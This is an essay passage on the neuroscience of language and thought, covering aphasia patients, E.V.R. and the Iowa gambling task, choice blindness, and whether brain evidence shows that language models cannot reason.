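The scans would be much weaker evidence if the language network were not a real unit of the brain. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) make this objection in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter about the review by Fedorenko and colleagues. They propose that the supposed network is a set of hubs that are active whenever people use language and that coordinate many other regions. Those other regions change with the context and the kind of language, so they disappear from the results when researchers average over many sentences. If they are right, inactive hubs during a logic problem wouldn't show that people weren't using language, because other parts of the language system could still be active.

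Drijvers, Small and Skipper also call the localizer circular, because researchers use language to pick out the areas and then report that those areas prefer language. They add that reading isolated sentences in a scanner is very different from conversation, which involves faces and gestures. They ask whether anyone believes that the language network would still understand text if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat.

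Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply, and Fedorenko (2025) also responded in a series of social media posts. Drijvers, Small and Skipper had described averages over tens of thousands of voxels, but Fedorenko points out that each language area contains only tens of voxels, and that single voxels respond strongly and consistently to sentences. Fedorenko agrees that many parts of the brain track meaning, but says that voxels in the language network do so only when the meaning is expressed in language. That is slightly too strong, because the network also responds modestly when people judge the meaning of pictures.

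The circularity objection fails for reasoning. Although choosing voxels that respond to sentences makes a strong response to sentences likely, it doesn't make a weak response to sums or syllogisms likely. If language and logic used the same voxels, this method would show it. The thought experiment about the vat also fails, at least as an objection to the studies of reasoning. Kean and colleagues expect the language network to exchange information constantly with the systems for knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't expect it to understand much on its own.

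The language network's borders are less certain than its existence. MIT's *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought* reports on a study led by Agata Wolna, which found more language areas in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and elsewhere in the cortex. All the areas together take up about 5 per cent of the brain's volume. Kean and colleagues measured only five areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, so their results don't show how the newly found areas respond to logic.

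The evidence from patients doesn't depend on where anyone draws the borders. If language and logic depended on the same widely spread regions, it would be surprising for damage to one side of the brain to take away so much of G.S.'s grammar while leaving most of his logic intact.

### Does language create thought?

Some linguists and philosophers give language a larger role than these experiments can easily test. Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* draws on Noam Chomsky's minimalist programme, which tries to explain grammar by the simplest possible operations for combining words. Watumull argues that language, like art, isn't for anything, though people can use it to communicate. On this view, language creates thoughts rather than expressing ones that already exist, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. Watumull's examples of such thoughts are sentences and mathematical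 proofs.

If a sentence counts as a thought, language creates some thoughts by definition, and no patient could show otherwise. The claim that language creates thought becomes testable if it means that the operations of grammar also build the thoughts people use to solve problems. Someone who can no longer tell from a sentence who splashed whom should then struggle with nested arithmetic and rules about lists, but the patients mostly don't. A defender could reply that the operation that combines ideas survives and has only lost its connection to words, a possibility that Varley and colleagues allow for arithmetic. But that operation would then work without English grammar and without most of the language network, which is close to what Fedorenko and Kean believe.

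Kean and colleagues also doubt that sentences are a good medium for logic, because sentences are often vague or ambiguous. "Everyone in the office has a key" might mean that there is one shared key or one key each, and an inference that is valid under one meaning can be invalid under the other. They favour the idea that people reason in something like short computer programs that can handle probabilities. Others think that people build mental models, which are closer to spatial simulations of a problem. Brain scans haven't yet shown which theory is right, so the evidence that people don't reason in language is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

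The claim that adults can reason outside the language network is well supported for arithmetic, finding rules and understanding false beliefs, where the evidence from patients and scans agrees. It is less secure for pure deduction and planning, which researchers have hardly tested in patients. Profound cases are also few, and some results come from the same person, S.A., whom Kean and colleagues thank for contributing to neuroscience for more than three decades. A patient may have had an unusual brain before the injury, or have found new ways to solve problems after it. S.A. had 33 years to find them before the logic tests, but G.S. had only two, and scans of healthy adults make this explanation less likely for both patients.

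### Growing up without language

S.A. and G.S. learned to reason while they could still talk, so researchers have to study people who grew up with little language to find out whether it is necessary for learning. *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, by Morgan and Kegl, summarises earlier studies in which deaf people who learned a language late did worse on tests of false belief than deaf and hearing people of the same age who had learned one early.

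*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how deaf children at a newly expanded school in Nicaragua turned their home gestures into a shared sign language, which gained a complex structure within two cohorts of pupils. The first cohort grew up with an early, simple version, while younger signers learned a richer one that included signs for "know" and "think". For *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. They recorded how the signers talked about mental states and gave them a false-belief test that required very little language.

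The adults who had grown up with the simple version of Nicaraguan sign language understood false beliefs less well than younger signers, although they had more years of dealing with other people. Scientific American reports the conclusion that social experience can't substitute for language in developing this understanding. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* reports that the signers' understanding of false beliefs improved as their ways of expressing mental states became more sophisticated. This makes it less likely that the adults had missed a critical period in childhood.

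P.H., by contrast, still understood false beliefs after losing the grammar for describing them, so acquiring this ability seems to depend on language more than using it does. The Nicaraguan study doesn't show why language helps. A sign for "think" might give learners a new concept, or a richer language might just let people tell each other what they think, which would give learners many more examples.

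Similar contrasts appear in research on spatial search and number. Pyers holds, again from tests with Nicaraguan signers, that using landmarks to find things in a room also depends crucially on having acquired a language. Yet researchers who gave a related task to five people with aphasia concluded that language wasn't critical for it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that people who have no number words have trouble with exact quantities, even when they live in a culture that counts. Yet S.A. could add accurately despite his trouble with spoken number words.

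Baldo and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A woman they call Chelsea was born deaf to a hearing family in a rural area and had no language until she received hearing aids at 32. Until then, she could still manage everyday tasks such as household chores and looking after younger siblings. With the hearing aids, she learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "They are buy the grapes." Between the ages of 32 and 41, she scored in the average range or higher at copying patterns with blocks, doing jigsaws and spotting missing details, but was consistently impaired at arranging pictures into a story. On a test of visual matrices, she solved every item that only required completing a pattern, but only a fifth of those that required reasoning about relations.

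Chelsea also had no schooling before she was 32, which is a serious alternative explanation for her low scores. Baldo and colleagues respond that poor education should have lowered all her scores. They also tested her parents, who had left school after the sixth and ninth grades and scored normally. But six years of school is a lot more than none, and school may help more with abstract puzzles than with jigsaws. A single case can't separate the effects of missing language from those of missing everything people usually learn through it.

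Evidence from young children is mixed as well. They generalise from examples very early, and one study suggests that infants who can't yet talk reason that if one of two possibilities is false, the other must be true. Other researchers found that children as old as two and a half fail simple inferences of this kind. Kean and colleagues note that these children may lack the language they need, or that their memory and self-control may not yet be good enough for the test.

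Some reasoning abilities can therefore develop without language, but for others this is doubtful. Infants, other animals and deaf children without a language all draw inferences. To reason about exact numbers and false beliefs, people seem to need either language or something they ordinarily get only through it.

### Language as a tool for thinking

Lupyan and colleagues develop this point into a general theory. They argue that a language contains thousands of useful abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Almost any child can learn a system of number words, for example, though very few people could invent one. Each word also condenses a lot of information, which makes abstract ideas easier to hold in mind and combine. They conclude that a person or machine that learns a language well acquires a compressed model of the world its speakers describe, and they see the success of language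 models as evidence for this.

On this theory, language could affect thought even if the two use separate brain areas. Lupyan and colleagues compare reasoning with vision. Vision has its own brain areas, and nobody thinks that people see in words, but hearing a word can make people notice an object they would otherwise miss. Likewise, people learn new categories more easily when the categories have names. Some people with aphasia have trouble recognising that cherries and bricks are similar in colour, a comparison that requires ignoring every other property.

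Xie and Alanwar also treat language as compression, but reach a different conclusion about where thinking happens. They compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of one takes a few hundred thousand, because the word only has to point to what the listener already knows. If the knowledge is in the listener rather than the word, a person could lose the word and still know what it refers to, as many people with aphasia appear to do.

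Kean and colleagues accept that language can help people think, but reply that digits and diagrams help in the same way, by sparing people from holding every step in mind. People can also learn an idea from a sentence without later thinking about it in sentences, just as they can learn one from a picture without thinking in pictures. Lupyan and colleagues largely agree with this last point, saying that language can influence thought without being its medium.

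The reply works less well as an account of where ideas come from. Most children learn what digits mean with the help of number words, and most people learn to read diagrams by having someone explain them. In the Nautilus interview, Fedorenko says that culture strongly affects cognition but that people often confuse culture with language. The two are hard to separate in number systems, because counting is a cultural invention that people usually pass on in words.

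The claim that language adds nothing to thought has very little support, and the researchers who separate language from reasoning don't make it. The dispute is over whether language helps in ways that other symbols cannot. Kean and colleagues say that nobody knows yet and that the answer requires careful comparisons. Raising children without language to find out would be unethical, but Lupyan and colleagues suggest training some neural networks on language and others only on data without language, then comparing them on wordless versions of the same tasks. They predict that the networks without language would do well at the kinds of problem other animals solve, but would struggle with analogies and with working out what others believe.

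## Can people talk well about values that no longer guide them?

Some people can still reason after losing language, but this doesn't show whether people can lose reasoning and keep language. If language were sufficient for reasoning, everyone who speaks normally would also reason normally. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is not sufficient for thought, partly because genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome and Down syndrome cause intellectual disability but, they say, leave language close to typical. They also cite schizophrenia, and people who reason poorly after brain damage but seem to have full command of their language.

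Researchers dispute how intact language is in some of these groups. Children with Williams syndrome often start talking late, many people with Down syndrome have marked trouble with grammar, and disorganised speech is a common symptom of schizophrenia. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that there may be subtle deficits, but say that people with the genetic conditions can still process word meanings and build sentences, the abilities that matter for theories that people think in language. People with these conditions can also reason to some extent, so the evidence shows only that good language doesn't guarantee normal reasoning.

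Language and reasoning together don't guarantee good choices either. Some people keep both after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and still make decisions that ruin their lives.

### The patient E.V.R.

E.V.R. was careful and responsible until he was 35, when an operation to remove a brain tumour damaged this area on both sides. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985, and *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises what happened next. He lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon did too, and he had to move in with his parents.

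Yet his scores were normal or better on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence and attention. He had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which many people with aphasia find very hard. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him social problems and ethical dilemmas in words, and his solutions were comparable to those of healthy people. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, take this to mean that patients like E.V.R. can think of possible actions and imagine their outcomes as well as anyone, but have trouble acting on that knowledge.

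E.V.R. may have been unusually good at such problems. Schneider and Koenigs describe a later study of patients with similar damage, who came up with fewer workable solutions than other people did to imaginary problems, such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. Other patients did poorly at planning a budget or searching for an apartment. Some bad decisions may therefore happen because the person never thinks of a good option. To rule this out, researchers need a task that shows the person all the options.

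### The Iowa gambling task

Bechara and colleagues designed such a task. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards that look the same, and has to make as much profit as possible. On each turn, the player takes a card from any deck and receives some money. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player learns about only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

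| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties over ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, $1,250 in total | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but large, $1,250 in total | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, $250 in total | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare but larger, $250 in total | +$250 |

Players can't work out these totals exactly during the game. Even healthy people with excellent memories, who thought aloud and tried to keep track of the penalties, couldn't give figures for each deck. They had to estimate, as people do with most decisions in life.

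The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients started the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group. E.V.R. repeated the game three times over the following months and never improved, although healthy players did. Bechara and colleagues chose patients who were already known to make bad decisions, so the study doesn't show that everyone with this damage would play badly.

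In a 1997 follow-up, the researchers stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they had understood. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and is a common sign of emotion. Healthy players' skin conductance began to rise shortly before they made a risky choice, but the patients' did not. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that several patients realised which decks were bad but still chose from them.

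According to the somatic marker hypothesis, emotional signals linked to the state of the body mark an imagined outcome as good or bad. Someone without these signals could correctly describe a likely loss but feel no urge to avoid it.

### Did the patients stop caring about the outcome?

The 1997 experiment also seemed to show that healthy people choose well before they know why. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too vague. The original researchers had asked players to say all they knew about what was going on in the game, and people often leave out things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said which one they would pick if they had to stay with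 it. Students who were choosing well could nearly always identify a good deck and give figures that justified their choice.

The students' answers favoured the better decks more reliably than their choices did. Bechara and colleagues take this to show that even healthy people don't always act on what they know. Maia and McClelland (2005) give a simpler explanation, that sensible players keep trying other decks to learn more about them. So a gap between what someone says and does can be part of a good strategy.

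Maia and McClelland also suggest that the patients might keep choosing the bad decks just because they find it hard to abandon a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look best early in the game, and one of them pays out nine times before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. To test this explanation, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In an earlier and simpler experiment, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes had to touch one pattern and avoid another. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the patients could say that the rule had changed but didn't adapt their responses.

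Bechara and colleagues reply that people need an emotional signal to stop doing something that used to work, so their theory predicts difficulty with reversals. They add that many of these patients do very well at card sorting, in which the rule also changes. Maia and McClelland answer that card sorting requires switching from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, and that this depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They accept that the somatic marker hypothesis may be true, but think that every result can be explained without it.

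Both sides agree that some patients can say which choice is better and then make the worse one. They disagree about why, and this affects what the task shows about values. If the patients only have trouble with reversals, they may want to win as much as anyone. They would then be like the weak chess player who wants to win but can't, except that they know the better move.

Schneider and Koenigs describe studies that come closer to testing the priorities themselves. Patients with ventromedial damage chose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people, and their choices were inconsistent more often than other people's. For example, a patient might prefer apples to pears and pears to plums, but plums to apples. In another study, patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. These results are better evidence of damaged values than the gambling task results, although a preference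 for one fruit over another is a very minor example of a value.

### Moral judgements after the same kind of damage

E.V.R. answered ethical dilemmas normally, but *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) found that this damage can also affect what people say, not only what they do. The study tested six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. All six understood language normally, but a clinician rated them as showing little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life, based on interviews and reports from their families.

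The patients read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a proposed action in each. Their answers were normal when the scenario raised no moral question, and when it raised one but the harm was indirect, as in diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. Their answers were abnormal when the harm was direct and personal, as in pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Koenigs and colleagues then divided the 21 personal scenarios into two groups. In eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost all healthy people and every patient said no. The other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, divided opinion. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If half of healthy people would agree to an action, about 82 per cent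 of the patients would.

Koenigs and colleagues called the patients' answers utilitarian, meaning that the answers favoured the greatest total welfare. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios didn't pose a choice between welfare and duty. They had asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios, who judged that only eight of the 13 that divided opinion posed this choice. Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their data using this classification and found that the patients had given the utilitarian answer 71 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for healthy people and 49 per cent for people with other brain damage. The finding therefore holds under this classification, although it comes from only six patients.

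The reanalysis also covered nine scenarios in which duty conflicted with self-interest. The patients approved of the selfish action only 6 per cent of the time, similar to the rates in the other two groups (2 and 10 per cent). Yet Schneider and Koenigs report that when people with ventromedial damage played games with money in other researchers' experiments, they shared less with anonymous partners and were less likely to repay a partner who had trusted them. Together, the results suggest that such patients' condemnation of selfishness is a poor guide to how they treat other people, though they come from different experiments and so don't prove that any one patient condemned selfishness and then acted selfishly.

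In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Someone who had read only their answers about the bridge would probably have expected them to take the money. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the damage weakens compassion and guilt but also makes people quicker to anger when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points to another difference between the two tasks. Players of the ultimatum game gain or lose money, whereas people answering the dilemmas are only responding to an imaginary case.

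The age at which the damage occurs also matters. Schneider and Koenigs report that people who suffered ventromedial damage in infancy or early childhood approve of worse acts, including blatantly self-serving violence, than patients who were injured as adults. This is probably because people need this area to learn moral rules, and someone injured at 35 already knows them. Koenigs and colleagues similarly suggest that their patients relied on learned rules, such as not harming others for personal gain. On this account, E.V.R. could give good answers about how to live because he had learned them before his operation, when he still lived by them.

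### Explaining choices after the fact

People also give reasons that are not the causes of what they did. Some of the best-known examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to the right half of one patient's brain and a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech. When he then had to choose related pictures, his left hand, which the right half controlled, pointed to a shovel. They asked him why, and he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. A false account like this, given without meaning to deceive, is called confabulation.

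Such patients are rare, and their brains are unusual in more ways than the missing connection. But Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that healthy people do much the same. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had influenced them when asked.

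The shoppers may have been less wrong than this suggests. If a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair because it seems no worse than the last, position affects the choice only through the order of inspection. The shopper could then truthfully deny choosing a pair because it was on the right. As *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) points out, Nisbett and Wilson's method can reveal a mismatch between choices and explanations across a group, but not which individuals gave a wrong explanation.

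Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he secretly handed over the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of these three trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when later reports of having noticed something were included. They noticed no more often when the two faces were very different.

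Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for real choices. Some people must have invented their reasons, such as a man who had chosen a blonde woman but said he liked her dark hair. Other reasons still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar experiment with jam and tea, in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

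People might notice the swap but not want to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled this out. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports that people's pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported the swap, and argues that they detect it but hesitate to say so. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that how competent the experimenter seems also affects the results, so social pressures probably play some part.

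A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed the swap, since the brain can react to a surprise the person is unaware of. But if many participants did notice, the experiment is weak evidence that people don't know their own minds. Whether participants were mistaken or just being polite, it is still good evidence that people can give fluent, confident reasons for choices they didn't make. The detail, emotion and confidence of these reasons didn't let raters tell them apart from reasons for choices the participants had made.

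Most people have no firm preferences about the stockings, faces and jam used in these experiments. They would presumably be more likely to notice if two job offers were swapped. The experiments also tested single choices, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about what they value over the long term. In the gambling task, healthy people's answers to specific questions were a good guide to which decks were better.

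### Choosing without language

E.V.R.'s case shows that people can still talk well about values that no longer guide their choices. A double dissociation would also require someone with profound aphasia whose choices still follow stable priorities. Fedorenko and colleagues list abilities that survive severe aphasia, but making choices that follow stable priorities isn't among them.

This would not be hard to test. A patient could choose repeatedly between pairs of pictured foods without using words, and researchers could check whether the choices were consistent and whether they changed after a meal. The gambling task also needs few instructions. Success on these tasks would show that basic preferences don't depend on language, but it would reveal less about values such as honesty or loyalty, which people partly learn and discuss in words.

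What people say about their values is usually informative, because most people's words and choices come from the same history of learning and feeling. But the evidence suggests that what they say can be wrong. Brain damage can change a person's choices without making their words any less convincing. E.V.R.'s answers on paper showed that he knew how a sensible person would behave, but his bankruptcy and broken marriage were better evidence of how he himself would behave.

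## Does the brain evidence show that models trained on text cannot reason or understand?

Patients such as G.S. and E.V.R. show that language, reasoning and choice can come apart in people. Many writers now use the same research to argue about language models. Their argument usually has this form:

1. In the human brain, language is separate from thought.
2. Language models are models of language.
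3. Therefore, language models do not think.

Both premises sound reasonable, but the conclusion also depends on a premise that people rarely state: a system that learns language can acquire only the abilities of the brain's language network. Without that premise, the argument is only about where in the brain people think, and doesn't establish what a computer could learn from their writing.

### Two mistaken inferences

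Mahowald and colleagues made a more careful argument in a 2023 preprint, published in 2024. They warned against inferring good thought from good language, as people do when they take a long, coherent answer as proof of knowledge. They also warned against inferring poor language from poor thought, as some critics did when they noticed that language models lacked common sense and concluded that they couldn't be good models of human language.

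The inference from good language to good thought is logically equivalent to the inference from poor thought to poor language, so one system that writes well and reasons badly refutes both. G.S., who reasons well despite poor language, refutes only the inference from poor language to poor thought. None of these cases supports an inference from good language to poor thought, and the popular argument depends on something close to that inference.

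Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence, at least in English. In one test, the task is to pick the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86 per cent, and people scored 89 per cent.

Models' functional competence was uneven. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and the later GPT-4 still struggled with large numbers. Models sometimes wrote that something didn't exist and then referred to it, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Some researchers announced that models had mastered stories about false beliefs, but the models scored below chance when other researchers added versions in which somebody tells the character the truth.

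Mahowald and colleagues wrote that text contains so much information about the world that a model trained only on text could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence. They suspected that such a model would need separate machinery for formal and functional competence. Engineers could build this in, or it might emerge during training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for this separation inside existing models.

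### The argument in public debate

Much of this caution disappeared as the argument spread. In 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, published an essay in The Verge called "Large Language Mistake". Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, quotes its central claim that language models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language". Riley cited the brain scans and the patients with aphasia, and concluded that no number of data centres would make the models think. The blogger rollofthedice2 writes in *The Larger Language Mistake* that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and that a US federal court cited it within days.

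The logic study by Kean and colleagues revived the argument in July 2026. Huxiu's *MIT脑科学研究证实逻辑推理不依赖语言，思维与语言可分离* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, presents the study as support for LeCun's view that language models alone won't lead to general intelligence. It also credits the study with a plan for building AI in the order infants develop, with a model of the world first, then reasoning, then language. But Kean and colleagues tested only people, so their results can't show in what order a machine has to learn. The article also mentions research in which switching off a model's language units left its physical reasoning intact. If that is right, the model contains more than language, which undermines the article's conclusion.

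Critics of language models also differ in what they claim. According to Landymore, LeCun argues that general intelligence requires systems trained on physical data about a three-dimensional world. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, and points to what young children can do. Riley later said his point was that more text won't be enough to produce all-knowing robots. These claims are all much weaker than the claim that language models do not think at all. Someone could accept all three and still believe that the models reason about mathematics.

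### What a model can learn from text

The premise that language and thought are separate in the brain is well supported for adults and for several kinds of reasoning. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that cases of brain damage don't show that the two develop separately. This matters because people may learn an ability through language and later exercise it without language, as the Nicaraguan signers and P.H. illustrate, and a machine might do the same.

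rollofthedice2 makes a related point about information. Separate brain areas can carry information about the same things, and Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson themselves write that language reflects human thought. What people write includes the results of their reasoning and often some of the steps, so a system that predicts text well has to predict those too.

Arithmetic shows how next-token prediction can reward more than skill with language. Suppose a web page contains "362 + 759 = 1121" and the model has to predict what comes after the equals sign. Two three-digit numbers can add up to anything from 200 to 1,998. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over these 1,799 possibilities incurs a penalty of log 1,799, or about 7.5, for the whole answer, while a model that can add incurs almost none. A model could also memorise the answers, but there are 810,000 such pairs of numbers, and one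 method of adding works for them all. Next-token prediction therefore rewards learning to add, and S.A.'s case suggests that adding is not a grammatical skill.

If Lupyan and colleagues are right that learning a language means acquiring a compressed model of the world, training on text rewards reasoning about far more than arithmetic. But rewarding reasoning doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. GPT-3 still had trouble with three-digit sums. Mahowald and colleagues also point out that text is poor training material in some respects, because training rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true, and people seldom write down what everybody knows.

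Riley adds that people know how to do things they can't easily explain, such as riding a bicycle. rollofthedice2 replies, correctly, that a detailed enough description lets a reader infer what cycling involves. But the reader might still be unable to ride, so Riley is probably right about bicycles. Riley's objection is much weaker for proofs and computer programs, because the finished product is text.

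The premise that language models are models of language is also out of date if it means that they only imitate text. Developers now train many models on images too, and connect them to tools such as calculators and search engines. They also reward correct answers, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Next-token prediction trains a model to produce what a person would probably have written, including common mistakes, whereas rewarding correct answers trains it to produce the right answer even if nobody has ever written it down. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly count people's ratings of a model's answers as non-linguistic information, so *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* left out models trained on human feedback to study what a model could learn from words alone.

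The weakest premise is the unstated one, that learning language yields only the abilities of the language network. In the brain, areas outside that network can do arithmetic, but a language model working without tools has to use the same set of parameters for both grammar and arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues accept that systems with different designs can in theory behave alike.

In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), Fedorenko calls the language network "a glorified parser", and the article likens it to a language model in the sense of a mindless processor of language. The clearest examples of systems that process language only shallowly in *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) are early models such as GPT-2, from 2019. A resemblance between the language network and GPT-2 does not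 show that the much larger models developers have since trained in additional ways also process language only shallowly.

### Reasoning results since 2024

Fedorenko told MIT News that until recently she was among those who thought neural networks capable of reasoning were still a long way off. She changed her view after developers produced reasoning models, which use a chain of thought and do much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming.

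Her group gave such models and human volunteers the same seven types of problem, timing the people and counting the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same was true of whole types of problem, with arithmetic the easiest for both and puzzles about transforming coloured grids the hardest. This doesn't show that models and people use the same method, since a problem with more steps could take longer by almost any method. But the match would be a strange coincidence if the length of the chains had nothing to do with solving the problems.

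Stronger evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program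 that checks proofs, has certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have read and understood the proof.

The models couldn't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had found them. Lean would also reject a bad proof, however fluently it was written. Producing steps blindly and keeping whatever passes the check wouldn't work either, because even with only ten options at each step, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences for a proof of 100 steps, far too many to try. Some part of the system has to pick out promising steps, and it is hard to call that anything but reasoning.

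These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't reason. They don't show that next-token prediction alone would have been enough, because developers also train current models in other ways. Mahowald and colleagues may therefore still be right in their narrower claim that next-token prediction doesn't necessarily lead to functional competence. Riley also argued that AI will never replace one scientific framework with another, because it can't become dissatisfied with the ideas in its training data. Proving a conjecture within existing mathematics doesn't test that prediction.

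Models' performance is also still uneven. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's staff graded the models against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, though the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

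The weak spots of language models have moved from three-digit sums to research judgement. One would expect this if much of the progress came from rewarding answers that a program can check, because no simple program can check whether a report has picked out the right finding. The separation of language from thought in the brain doesn't explain the pattern, because if it prevented models from reasoning, they should have failed at the mathematics too.

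### Shallow and deep understanding

Some critics accept that a model can solve problems but deny that it understands anything. Denning and colleagues point out that these critics don't all mean the same thing by "understanding". Some think it requires a link between words and experience, while others think it requires common sense or logic. In people, these abilities lie largely outside the language network, so a model without them could still understand sentences in a narrower sense.

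Casto and colleagues build a theory on this difference. Shallow understanding means recognising the words, working out how they fit together and forming a rough representation of the sentence's meaning. The language network can do this with what it has learned about how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog, so it doesn't seem to check sentences against knowledge of the world.

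For deep understanding, the language network has to export this content to other brain areas, which build a model of the people, objects or places involved. Someone who reads that a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another might picture him scraping it off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together. People often don't go this far, for example when they half-listen to a spouse complaining about the day. They can also fail to notice that a sentence has no sensible meaning, as with "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until they try to explain it.

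The best evidence that the brain exports content from its language areas to other areas comes from the theory of mind network, which responds when people merely read about what a character believes. The evidence for physical reasoning and navigation is preliminary. Researchers don't yet know whether the area that recognises faces responds when people read a description of a face. Casto and colleagues add that activity in these areas doesn't guarantee understanding, because a reader can try to picture a scene and fail. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure from people's behaviour how deeply they have understood something.

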